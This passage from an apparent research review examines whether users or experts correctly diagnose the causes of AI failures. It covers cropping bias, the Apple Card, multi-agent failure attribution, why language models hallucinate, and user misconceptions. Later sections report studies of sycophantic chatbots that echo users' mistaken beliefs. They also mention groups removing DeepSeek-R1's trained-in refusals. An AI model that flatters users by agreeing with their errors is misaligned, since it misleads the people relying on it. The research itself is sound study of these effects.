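| It shows women's bodies instead of their faces | It missed the head in about 3% of Twitter's sample, for men and women alike, but showed the body in 41% of the red-carpet photographs | Yes, in certain photographs |
| It has learned to look at women as men do | The bad crops centred on logos, accessories and the numbers on sports jerseys | No evidence for it |

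Even with full access to the software, Yee and colleagues couldn't say for certain why it favored white faces. Their best guess was contrast, since pale skin stands out against the dark backgrounds common in their photographs. In support of this, when they scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the software favored Black men over white men, and it favored white women by a smaller margin. They also point out that relying on a single point exaggerates small differences, because a face that scores only slightly higher still gets the whole preview. Prabhu and colleagues found that changing the shape, lighting or background of the pictures could greatly change the results, so no single percentage describes how biased the software was.

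The gaps in the users' diagnosis made little difference to the remedy. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) announced that the company had stopped automatically cropping photographs of standard proportions, because people should decide for themselves how to crop their pictures. Users had correctly traced the fault to the cropping software, and removing the software prevents the failure whether the cause is contrast, logos or something else. The mechanism would have mattered if Twitter had wanted to repair the software instead. Retraining it on women's eye movements, for example, would probably not have stopped it from centring on a sponsor's logo.

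### The Apple Card

In November 2019 the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's. He wrote, in a post quoted by PaymentsJournal, that he and his wife had no separate accounts or assets and that it was hard to reach a human who could correct the problem. Such complaints led to accusations that the card discriminated against women.

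The New York State Department of Financial Services (2021) reviewed documents and data from Apple and Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the Apple Card, and interviewed many of the people who had complained. It found no evidence that the bank had discriminated against women, either deliberately or in effect. It did find poor customer service and a lack of transparency, and reported that the public discussion had revealed misconceptions about "shared finances" between spouses.

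The couples' reasoning resembled a causal test. Each husband and wife shared a household and money, so the difference in their credit limits seemed to come from their sex. But the comparison didn't hold everything else fixed, because spouses who share a bank account can have different credit histories. Hansson's case is harder to dismiss because his wife had the better credit score, and a finding of no discrimination doesn't explain why her limit was so low.

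The complaints still did some good. According to Banking Dive, Apple and Goldman Sachs changed a policy that had made approved applicants wait six months to appeal their credit terms. The people who complained had probably misdiagnosed the cause of the low limits, but they drew attention to a different fault.

### Blame as a signal

Complaints can therefore be useful even when the diagnosis in them is wrong. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, turn this into a general argument. They accept that an AI system cannot be morally responsible for anything, and they warn that blaming it can protect the people who built and deployed it. But they think institutions should treat public blame as diagnostic information about where something has gone wrong. They distinguish three kinds of blame:

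- Ignorance, where people blame a system because they don't understand how it works. This suggests that the company has not explained it well enough.
- Diminished control, where people say that the system overruled them or that they could not change its decision. This suggests that it has taken too much authority away from humans.
- Condemnation, where people say that the system did something it should never be allowed to do. This suggests that its design or use has violated a shared norm.

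The Apple Card complaints fit this scheme quite well. Wozniak's remark about not reaching a human is a case of diminished control, and the regulator did find poor customer service. But matching a complaint to a fault is easy once somebody has found the fault. *Learn from the blame game* is an opinion article with no new data, and does not test whether a company could find problems sooner by sorting complaints this way.

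The scheme also makes no allowance for mistaken blame. A patient who doesn't understand why an insurer's software rejected a claim may sound the same whether the rejection was right or wrong. A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret. Killoran and Park discuss a lawsuit alleging that the insurer UnitedHealth used a faulty algorithm to deny care and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies this and says that human reviewers made the decisions. If the allegation is true, nearly all the affected patients never appealed, and an insurer that looked only at appeals would have underestimated the problem.

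### Which audits people remember

These cases don't show how often users are right. Shen and colleagues started with well-known examples, then searched the news and social media for more, which is reasonable for an exploratory study but likely to miss accusations that came to nothing. If 10,000 people a year publicly accused an algorithm of something and only 1% were right, there would still be 100 true stories a year, more than enough to fill a list of 15.

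But audits also become famous for reasons other than being right. From about 2011, small business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. The accusation attracted wide publicity and led to lawsuits, but the lawsuits failed and nobody proved the bias. Guests on Booking.com noticed that if they gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question, the site still scored it 2.5 out of 10. They were right, and anyone could check it, but few people heard about it. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp case spread because the owners' livelihoods were at stake and they had a forum to talk to one another.

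Even the Booking.com users agreed only on what the site did, not on why. Some thought it was deliberately flattering mediocre hotels, and others thought the calculation contained an error. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1 and let guests choose an overall score themselves, which fixed the problem without anyone having to settle which explanation was right.

Auditing a chatbot is harder. Twitter and Booking.com users could repeat one another's tests and expect the same result, so a false claim about what the software did was easy to expose. If one chatbot user reports a failure and another can't reproduce it, both reports may be accurate.

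## The view that experts, given the same evidence, do little better

When two chatbot users can't reproduce each other's failures, an AI engineer who reads the same two conversations may not be able to explain them either. Proponents of the third view accept that lay people often name the wrong cause. They attribute this mainly to missing evidence and to causes that depend on one another, and they expect that an expert with only the user's evidence would also be guessing.

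### Why expertise might not help

Different faults can produce the same symptom. A chatbot might give the wrong refund period because of an outdated page, an error stored in the model's weights or a badly written hidden instruction. An engineer can list more possible causes than a customer can, but neither can tell from the conversation which one occurred. If every cause would produce the same answer equally often, then by Bayes' rule, seeing the answer doesn't change the probabilities the diagnostician started with.

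Experts may start with better guesses about the cause of a failure, because they are more likely to know which faults are common. So the view has to be that expertise helps, but adds little compared with what anyone would gain from seeing the documents the chatbot had retrieved.

### Data scientists and planted faults

Some of the best evidence about experts comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), a study in which Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted faults for participants to find. The researchers gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant also had charts from one of two popular tools, InterpretML and SHAP, that show how much each piece of information, such as age, influences the model's predictions.

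The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants remarked on it. One noticed that the data used three different names for federal employees, three noticed that two columns recorded the same facts about education, and three questioned an arbitrary grouping of working hours. In total, participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections, even though the researchers gave credit for any expression of confusion or suspicion. Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and one who saw the jump at 38 but could not explain it said that it made sense.

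They did better on two broader questions. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model.

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, at most 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant. Some respondents saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important factors appeared the most important. They had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did.

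The study shows that experts can be confident in bad diagnoses. But it fits poorly with the claim that the obstacle is missing evidence, because the participants had the altered data and could have counted how many people were 38. Survey participants who had used machine learning for longer also read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues tested no lay people, so nobody knows whether the data scientists' 11 out of 44 was much better than an untrained person would have done.

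### When one fault hides another

Even complete evidence may not identify a single part of a system as the cause of a failure if the parts depend on one another. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that captioned photographs in three stages. A detector listed words for what was in the picture. A language model, far simpler than today's, then composed 500 possible captions from those words without access to the picture, and a ranker chose the caption that fitted best.

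One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. The detector had suggested "blender" with a score of 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the ranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. Any of the three could have prevented the mistake. In another photograph, of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer". Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave teddy bears in glasses such a low probability that the new caption described a person.

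Nobody can divide the blame cleanly in such cases. Suppose a shop's search tool should supply prices with sales tax included but leaves the tax out for 60 of 100 products. Someone noticed this and, instead of repairing the tool, added a hidden instruction telling the chatbot to add tax to every price. The chatbot now gets those 60 prices right and overstates the other 40.

| Search tool | Hidden instruction | Right prices out of 100 |
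|---|---|---|
| Faulty | In place | 60 |
| Repaired | In place | 0 |
| Faulty | Removed | 40 |
| Repaired | Removed | 100 |

Repairing the tool or removing the instruction alone makes wrong prices more common, so a tester who changes one thing at a time would count neither the tool nor the instruction as a cause. Making both changes removes every error. If the shop repairs the tool first, the repair seems to lose 60 right answers and removing the instruction seems to gain 100. In the opposite order, removing the instruction loses 20 and repairing the tool gains 60. The Shapley value, which averages over the possible orders, attributes the whole net gain of 40 right answers to the instruction and none to the tool, although the trouble began with the tool.

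The shop could also make the tool leave the tax out of every price. That would correct all 100 answers with the instruction still in place, so the tool would look like the only cause. Two competent engineers who know all the facts could therefore blame different components, depending on which repair each has in mind.

Nushi and colleagues measured these effects by paying online workers to correct each component's output and then running the rest of the system on the corrected version. Before any corrections, 57.8% of the captions for 1,000 photographs were satisfactory. Correcting only the detector's list of activities lowered the share to 57.1%. Correcting everything in the detector's list raised it to 68.0%, correcting the language model to 59.3%, and correcting the ranker to 73.6%. All the corrections together raised it to 86.9%.

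The system's designers had full access to it, but they wrongly assumed the detector was the component most worth improving. Nobody had run the test until then, which cost $1,850 for the complete set of corrections.

### Which agent, and which step?

The same difficulty is now common in multi-agent systems, where several AI agents share a task. For example, one plans the work, another browses the web and a third reads files. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 such systems in a dataset called Who&When, and asked experts to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

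They defined the responsible step with a version of the causal test. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ′ be the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t, with the earlier steps unchanged. Then

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and 0 otherwise.

A mistake with Δ = 1 is a decisive error, and if a run contains several, the earliest one counts. But the labelling procedure didn't include running τ′, so the experts had to judge what would have happened by reading the logs and, where an agent had used the web, visiting the same sites.

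Three specialists in AI agents spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each labelled a third of the runs and marked between 15% and 30% of their answers as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. The final labels are therefore a consensus, which is weaker evidence of what caused a failure than testing the cause would be.

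Zhang and colleagues also had language models attempt the same task. The best method for identifying the agent, using GPT-4o, was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. Guessing would have identified the right agent 29% of the time in automatically generated systems and 12% in a hand-built one. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in identifying the step fell almost to zero. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which were then among the strongest reasoning models, were not consistently better.

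The models did better when the researchers pooled their answers. All three methods were often wrong about individual runs, but they correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures in the hand-built system. Pooled diagnoses can therefore help an engineer decide where to start looking.

### How far experts agree

If experts could identify the cause of a failure from its log, they should usually agree about it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three people with between five and more than ten years' experience in AI were asked to mark every step that had contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

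The experts disagreed, according to In and colleagues, because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. An expert who expected the agents to search the web first might blame the step where they began writing code, while another might see nothing wrong with that step. If this is right, many failures have no single correct diagnosis, and benchmarks such as Who&When mark reasonable answers as wrong.

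This is probably true of some failures, as the sales tax example suggests. But people are likely to disagree more when asked to mark every suspicious step than when asked for one decisive step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), experts chose one component and one step for each of 220 failures. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) reports similar agreement, 0.71, between two researchers who assigned causes to 60 failed runs by AI agents trying to break into computer systems as a security test.

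People agree more closely about symptoms. In *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators sorted faulty answers into 15 categories, with an agreement of 0.83. Most of the categories describe what is visibly wrong, such as an answer that is cut short or in the wrong format. None of these figures shows that the experts were right, since several people can make the same mistake.

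### More evidence or more training?

Chen and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether missing evidence is the obstacle. They had the same automated method diagnose failures from each component's outputs alone and from a full record of its inputs and outputs. The method found the right step 17% of the time with outputs alone, 30% with the full record, and 33% when it could also re-run the system to test possible diagnoses. They also estimated that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably traced from the logs supplied, which contain only outputs.

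This supports the third view, because the diagnostician stayed the same and only the evidence improved. But even with the full record, the method was wrong about the step about 70% of the time.

Training can matter as much as evidence in diagnosing failures. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a model to trace failures and compared it with general-purpose models given the same logs. The specialised model found the right step 63% of the time, nearly twice as often as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

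| Diagnosis by | Evidence or training | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods in Zhang and colleagues | Outputs only | 54% | 14% |
| Method in Chen and colleagues | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The same method | Full record | 66% | 30% |
| The same method | Full record and re-running | 67% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Jiang and colleagues | No special training | 54% | 33% |
| ASCon in Jiang and colleagues | Trained to trace failures | 81% | 63% |

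The three papers used different collections of failures, so only rows from the same paper are comparable. ASCon was also trained on labels produced by an automated process, partly by planting faults, so it may have learned to detect signs of planting that real failures would lack. Still, if training makes this much difference to people too, experts should do much better than lay people given the same evidence.

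Other recent results are mixed. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that a more structured analysis of each run raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 2–4% to 28–31%. For *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each judged which step was at fault in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 (51%), and 384 needed human review. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that Who&When now has a successor with 12,000 failed runs, which will give researchers more to test on.

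### The same explanations, read by two groups

Fewer studies show the same AI system to people with and without training. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots trying, not always successfully, to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food.

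The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in plain English, such as needing to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another just announced each move. The third displayed five unlabelled numbers, the program's estimates of how much reward each possible action would bring. These numbers show which action the program rated highest but not why.

Participants ranked the robots on qualities such as how intelligent and understandable they seemed. Both groups tended to rank the robot that gave reasons highest, and both read too much into the numbers. Many students assumed they could use the numbers to debug the robot if it failed, even though they didn't know what the numbers meant. Some of the people without AI training took their own confusion as a sign of the robot's intelligence. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed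 it to be intelligent".

A little training in AI thus seems to have replaced one mistake with another, though it helped a few students work out that each number stood for an action and that the robot chose the action with the highest number. These students were undergraduates rather than experts, and an engineer who works with such programs every day would probably have recognised the numbers. Ehsan and colleagues studied people's impressions of the explanations and never asked anyone why a robot had failed, so their results can't show which group would have diagnosed the failures better.

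### Experts don't normally work with a customer's evidence

The most serious objection to this view is that it compares people under conditions experts rarely face. An engineer at the shop can look up which documents the chatbot retrieved, replace the old returns page and ask the question 20 more times. An engineer given only a customer's transcript loses most of what makes an engineer useful, so a tie with a lay person would be weak evidence about who diagnoses failures better in practice.

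"The same evidence" is also ambiguous. An engineer with access only to the customer's chat window can still collect better evidence than most customers would, for example by repeating the question in several new conversations, changing one detail at a time, or asking the chatbot to quote the page it is relying on. Expertise could therefore make a large difference when people can continue a conversation, even if it makes little difference when they can only read a finished one.

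The objection is sound, but experts don't always use the advantages they have. Kaur's data scientists could have examined the altered data more closely, and the designers of the captioning system relied on an untested assumption about the detector. Re-running a system helps only if the tester suspects the right cause, which may be why re-running added just three percentage points in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Full access doesn't guarantee a quick diagnosis either, as when Claude gave degraded answers for weeks in 2025.

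### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to give lay people and experts the same AI failures, with known causes, and compare their diagnoses. Existing experiments each do only part of this. The StarCraft researchers planted failures but didn't compare their players with AI engineers. Kaur and colleagues planted faults but tested only data scientists, and Ehsan and colleagues compared two groups but didn't ask them for diagnoses.

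A decisive study could start with a working customer-service chatbot and plant one fault at a time, such as an outdated page, a bad hidden instruction, a dropped turn of conversation or an ambiguous request. The researchers would confirm each cause with the causal test. They would use each kind of fault equally often, so that nobody could score well by always blaming the same thing. They would also add a few failures with two interacting causes and accept more than one answer for those.

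The participants would be lay people, programmers who had never built an AI system, and AI engineers. Within each group, the researchers would randomly give people one of three levels of access: a finished conversation, a live chat window, or the full logs with permission to change the system. Everyone would say where the fault was, how it caused the failure and how sure they were, then choose a repair. The researchers would apply each repair to a copy of the chatbot and measure the failure rate again, because a vague diagnosis might still lead to a repair that works.

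If missing evidence is the main obstacle, the three groups should score about the same on finished conversations, and all of them should improve greatly with the full logs. If training matters most, the engineers should already be well ahead on the finished conversations. If experts owe their advantage to knowing how to investigate, the gap should be small on finished conversations and widen with more access. The study would need about 170 independent diagnoses from each group at each level of access to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, 40% and 55% correct. It would need somewhat more if each person diagnosed several failures.

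## Do wrong ideas about how AI works lead to wrong diagnoses?

AI engineers understand how AI works better than most people do. If that helps them diagnose failures, people with false beliefs about AI should tend to blame the wrong thing, and teaching them how it works should improve their diagnoses. Surveys show that false beliefs are common. Showing that these beliefs cause bad diagnoses is harder, because people can act sensibly on a false theory, as Kempton's thermostat users did.

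### What people think chatbots do

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed a representative sample of 2,301 American adults. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. But when asked what a chatbot does with a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the answer the survey counted as correct, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database.

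In the same survey, 51% of respondents knew that "hallucination" means a falsehood that a language model makes up and presents as fact. Another 21% thought it meant the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant too many questions had overwhelmed the AI.

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at Khalifa University more directly about causes: "Do you know why LLMs [large language models] hallucinate?" Fifty-two offered an explanation, though nine of them said they were unsure. Five said they didn't know, and six skipped the question.

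Most students blamed the way the models generate text. More than 40% of these comments mentioned statistical prediction. Others pointed out that the model answers whether or not it knows, or that nothing checks whether the answer is true. In twenty comments, students blamed the training data, citing gaps in ten, errors in eight and bias in two. Some students blamed ambiguous or incomplete prompts, and some said in general terms that the models can't think or don't understand. The remaining explanations were plain misconceptions. One student described the model as checking its dataset for the closest match, another suspected errors in the code, and a third thought that hallucination happens "when tokens get very large" (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit).

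These students knew far more about computers than most people do, so the general public would probably do worse. For *Error Imaginations*, Knor (2025) ran two focus groups with 24 German university students from fields such as law, design and sustainability management. They discussed mock chatbot answers to political questions, some false and some refusals. Participants tended to see errors either as technical limitations that come with the technology or as the user's mistakes. Knor argues that both explanations repeat the industry's own framing and shift responsibility away from the companies. This was a pilot study, and most participants had never used a chatbot for political information, so they were mostly explaining errors they had imagined. Many said they avoided using AI this way, so they never tested their explanations.

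### Why language models make things up

To judge whether these beliefs are right, we need an account of the real causes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to two stages of training. They begin by asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, whereas a database would have returned the same entry each time, or nothing.

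During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of text which statements are likely. Some facts follow patterns, such as the spelling of common words, and models rarely get these wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen too little about a person can't work out their birthday. But it has learned what birthdays look like and can produce a plausible one.

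Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: producing true statements and recognising them. Suppose the model faces a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods. It "accepts" a statement if the probability it gives to producing that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. If m is the share of the test it gets wrong, then

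err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, |V| is the number of plausible true statements, and δ, which is usually small after pretraining, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The reasoning takes three steps:

- Each falsehood that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts 10% of all the falsehoods, it must therefore produce falsehoods more than 10% of the time.
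- If the model rejects some truths, a well-calibrated model still gives the statements it rejects about as much total probability as they have in the training text. The rejected truths are too few and too improbable to account for much of this, so most of it goes to falsehoods.
- The test gives truths and falsehoods half the weight each, so adding the two kinds of mistake together doubles m.

Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of right to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is only about 0.003. If a well-calibrated model misjudged 30% of statements about birthdays, at least about 59% of the birthdays it produced would be false. A related result for rare facts is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Both results assume that the training text contains no errors,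 and the errors in real text would push these rates higher.

A model could avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know", and post-training, the second stage of training, could teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage that answer. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than "I don't know". If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, a guess would earn p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more likely right than wrong.

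Some errors occur even when the model has the facts it needs. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the question. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a model that represents the problem badly.

### How the beliefs compare

| Belief about why AI makes things up | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up answers in a database | Wrong | The weights contain no list of entries to look up, though many products add a search tool |
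| A script or a hidden person supplies the answers | Wrong | The model generates the text |
| The code has a bug | Wrong | Training that works as intended still produces these errors |
| The training data has gaps | Partial | Rare facts cause many errors, but counting letters requires no missing fact |
| The training data contains errors | Partial | They add to the problem, but perfect data wouldn't remove it |
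| The user's prompt was poor | Partial | It can cause a wrong answer, but the birthday question was clear |
| It is a technical limitation | Partial | True, but too vague to suggest a repair |
| It predicts the next word | Partial | This describes how most models write, but the mathematical argument doesn't depend on it |
| It answers whether or not it knows | Right | The usual tests reward guessing |

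The survey treated next-word prediction as the correct answer, but someone can know that a chatbot predicts words and still have no idea why it invents a birthday instead of saying it doesn't know. The student who came closest to the second cause had never seen ChatGPT admit that it had no answer, and concluded from this that it replies "just for the sake of giving me an answer".

A wrong theory can also lead to a right diagnosis. The shop's chatbot, for example, gives the wrong refund period because of an old page. A customer who thinks that chatbots look everything up will suspect an outdated entry, which is almost exactly right. A customer who knows that language models predict words may wrongly decide that the chatbot made the number up. If the chatbot had invented a discount code, the second customer would be right and the first would look for a faulty entry that doesn't exist. We therefore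 can't predict how many diagnoses will be wrong just by counting false beliefs in a survey, because the number also depends on which failures people meet.

### How a partly true idea misleads

The most persistent false ideas about AI tend to contain some truth. Lin describes six misconceptions, several of which have two opposite versions, and identifies what is true in each.

| Misconception | What is true in it |
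|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete | They do learn by predicting the next token |
| They produce the average of the internet | They do learn which continuations are more likely |
| They just memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but the product may store information elsewhere |
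| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral model | Some products do add separate filters |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks well without having a human-like mind |

The fourth misconception can lead to a correction that seems to work. Suppose Priya, a customer of the shop, tells the chatbot that the refund period is 30 days, not 60. It apologises and gives the right period for the rest of the conversation. She concludes that it hadn't learned the policy and now has. But her message has only become part of the text the model reads before each reply in that conversation. When the next customer starts a new conversation, the chatbot says 60 days again, because the old page is still there.

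If the product keeps notes about each user, Priya may also get the right answer the next day. That would seem to confirm her diagnosis, even though everyone else still gets the wrong answer. The company might one day use her conversation to train another model, but that wouldn't remove the page either. For such cases, Lin suggests asking where the product stores information and how it reuses it. Priya could learn a good deal by asking her question again from a friend's account.

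DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, illustrates the fifth misconception. In the official app, software on the company's servers interrupts or overwrites answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A user who sees this may conclude that a filter is hiding the model's real answer, and switch to a copy of the model that runs without the app. That diagnosis is only partly right, because training also built some of the censorship into the model's weights. The copy avoids the company's filter but may still refuse to answer or repeat the official line. Lin notes that independent groups reduced the refusals by training the model further or editing its weights.

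Sceptical slogans can mislead too. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as "just autocomplete" may give up on it when it gets a recent event wrong, correctly assuming that rewording the question won't supply the missing information but wrongly assuming that nobody can fix the failure. Lin cites a 2024 study in which giving GPT-4 search results improved its accuracy on factual questions by between 32.6% and 49.0%, with no change to the model.

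Lin's conceptual analysis shows how a false belief could waste someone's effort, but it contains no data on how often users make such mistakes. We would need experiments to find out whether better beliefs would prevent this wasted effort.

### Teaching people how a recommender works

The best-known experiment long predates today's chatbots. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when people learned how a music recommender chose songs. The recommender, AuPair, created internet radio stations from a library of more than 36,000 songs. Listeners could correct it by rating songs, asking for something more energetic, or telling it to prefer or avoid artists who fitted a description.

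The 62 participants were aged 18 to 35, and only one reported any familiarity with computer science. All of them took a 15-minute tutorial on using the controls. Thirty of them, chosen at random, spent another 15 minutes learning how AuPair worked, including how it measured the similarity between artists and where it got its descriptions of them. Knowing this could help them use it, since a distinctive word such as "Merseybeat" steers the recommender better than a common one such as "oldies". Participants then used AuPair at home for at least two hours over five days.

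Kulesza and colleagues measured understanding with six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve a given result. Each answer scored +1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by the participant's confidence on a scale from 1 to 4. The group with the extra lesson scored higher both at the start and five days later. Neither group's average score improved significantly after using AuPair, but the people without the lesson became more confident.

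| Result | With the extra lesson | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own understanding, day 1 (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Confidence in own understanding, day 5 (out of 7) | 5.3 | 5.25 |
| Participants who gained confidence with computers | 22 of 30 | 16 of 32 |
| Correlation between improved understanding and number of adjustments and checks | 0.39 | 0.01 |

So people without training in computing can learn in 15 minutes how a fairly complicated system works, and remember it. The evidence that this helped them fix the system is weaker. The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with their playlists, and people with higher final scores were not reliably more satisfied. Participants whose understanding improved most during the five days thought their effort more worthwhile, but improvement explained only 7% of the variation in those ratings. It explained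 6% of the variation in satisfaction, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

These last results are correlations, so they can't show that better understanding caused the benefit. People who enjoyed adjusting their stations may have learned more by doing so. Kulesza and colleagues doubt this because adjustments were correlated with improved understanding only in the group that had taken the lesson. But the randomized comparison is the stronger test, and in it the lesson changed what people knew without clearly improving the playlists.

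The experiment also had no planted fault for participants to diagnose. Only the listener could judge a playlist, and some complained that AuPair lacked the artists they wanted, which no adjustment could fix. AuPair was also easier to explain than a modern chatbot, because a short lesson could describe how it would respond to each control.

### Working with an AI whose errors people can't describe

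People usually need to notice which errors an AI makes before they can explain them. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* with 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online game that contributes to Alzheimer's research. Players watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

After practising and judging 40 videos alone, participants judged 80 more with recommendations from an AI assistant. For the first 40 of those, they saw the correct answer after each decision. The assistant was simulated, which let the researchers choose its mistakes. For every participant, it was right 75% of the time, making ten mistakes in each set of 40 videos. For some participants, nine of the ten were stalled vessels that it called flowing. For others, nine were flowing vessels that it called stalled,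 and for the rest, it made five mistakes of each kind.

At the end, 72% of users disagreed or were unsure when asked if they knew what types of errors the assistant made. Their doubt was justified. When users were asked which vessels it got wrong more often, only 4 of the 17 who answered about an assistant that mostly missed stalls were correct, as were 5 of the 16 whose assistant mostly raised false alarms. Together that is 9 of 33, or 27%, while picking at random among "stalled", "flowing" and "equal" would have given about a third. Most people chose "equal" with either assistant. Lack of evidence can't fully explain this, because participants had seen the right answers to 40 videos, on which the assistant made nine mistakes of one kind and one of the other. But they were concentrating on blood vessels, and nobody had told them to count the assistant's mistakes.

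The assistant still helped them, raising average accuracy from 66% to 73%. Participants rejected 68% of its wrong recommendations when it mostly raised false alarms, compared with 48% when it mostly missed stalls. They could reject more of them in the first case without understanding the assistant because they were already better at recognising flowing vessels. Working alone, they correctly identified about three-quarters of the flowing vessels but fewer than 60% of the stalled ones.

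People who know the subject can therefore catch an AI's mistakes even if they don't know what caused them. A shop worker who knows the refund policy will spot a wrong refund period whatever she believes about databases. But knowing the subject only helps people judge individual answers. To repair the assistant, someone would need to know at least that it was missing stalls, and most of these users didn't.

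### Attempts to correct beliefs

More recent work has changed what people believe while they search for planted faults. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to repair two small prediction models, each with four faults. One fault was that the training data had ten examples of one category for every example of the other. The students knew basic machine learning terms but were not fluent in the subject, so they were between lay people and experts.

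Each student worked with two chatbots based on GPT-4.1. One agreed with the student's mistaken ideas about the faults and the other corrected them. The researchers tested the students' beliefs before and after. With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and did significantly worse at repairing the model. They over-relied on the agreeable chatbot in 47.4% of their interactions with it, compared with 3% for the other. Most students (71%) noticed no difference between the two.

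This is the closest existing evidence that correcting people's ideas leads to better repairs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of those ideas. The chatbot that corrected misconceptions also gave better advice about the specific faults, so students could have done well by following that advice without understanding any more. The misconceptions were also about the models the students were repairing, not about how AI works in general.

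General lessons about AI have had mixed results. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, gave people a lesson in AI literacy and prompting before they worked on a ranking problem with a chatbot. Afterwards, the chatbot was less likely to copy their wrong rankings directly, and its advice improved. But their errors still got into its answers, which made their final results worse. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which a short lesson did not reduce people's reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. These studies measured how people used AI, but none scored people's explanations of failures with known causes.

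### Changing beliefs and scoring diagnoses

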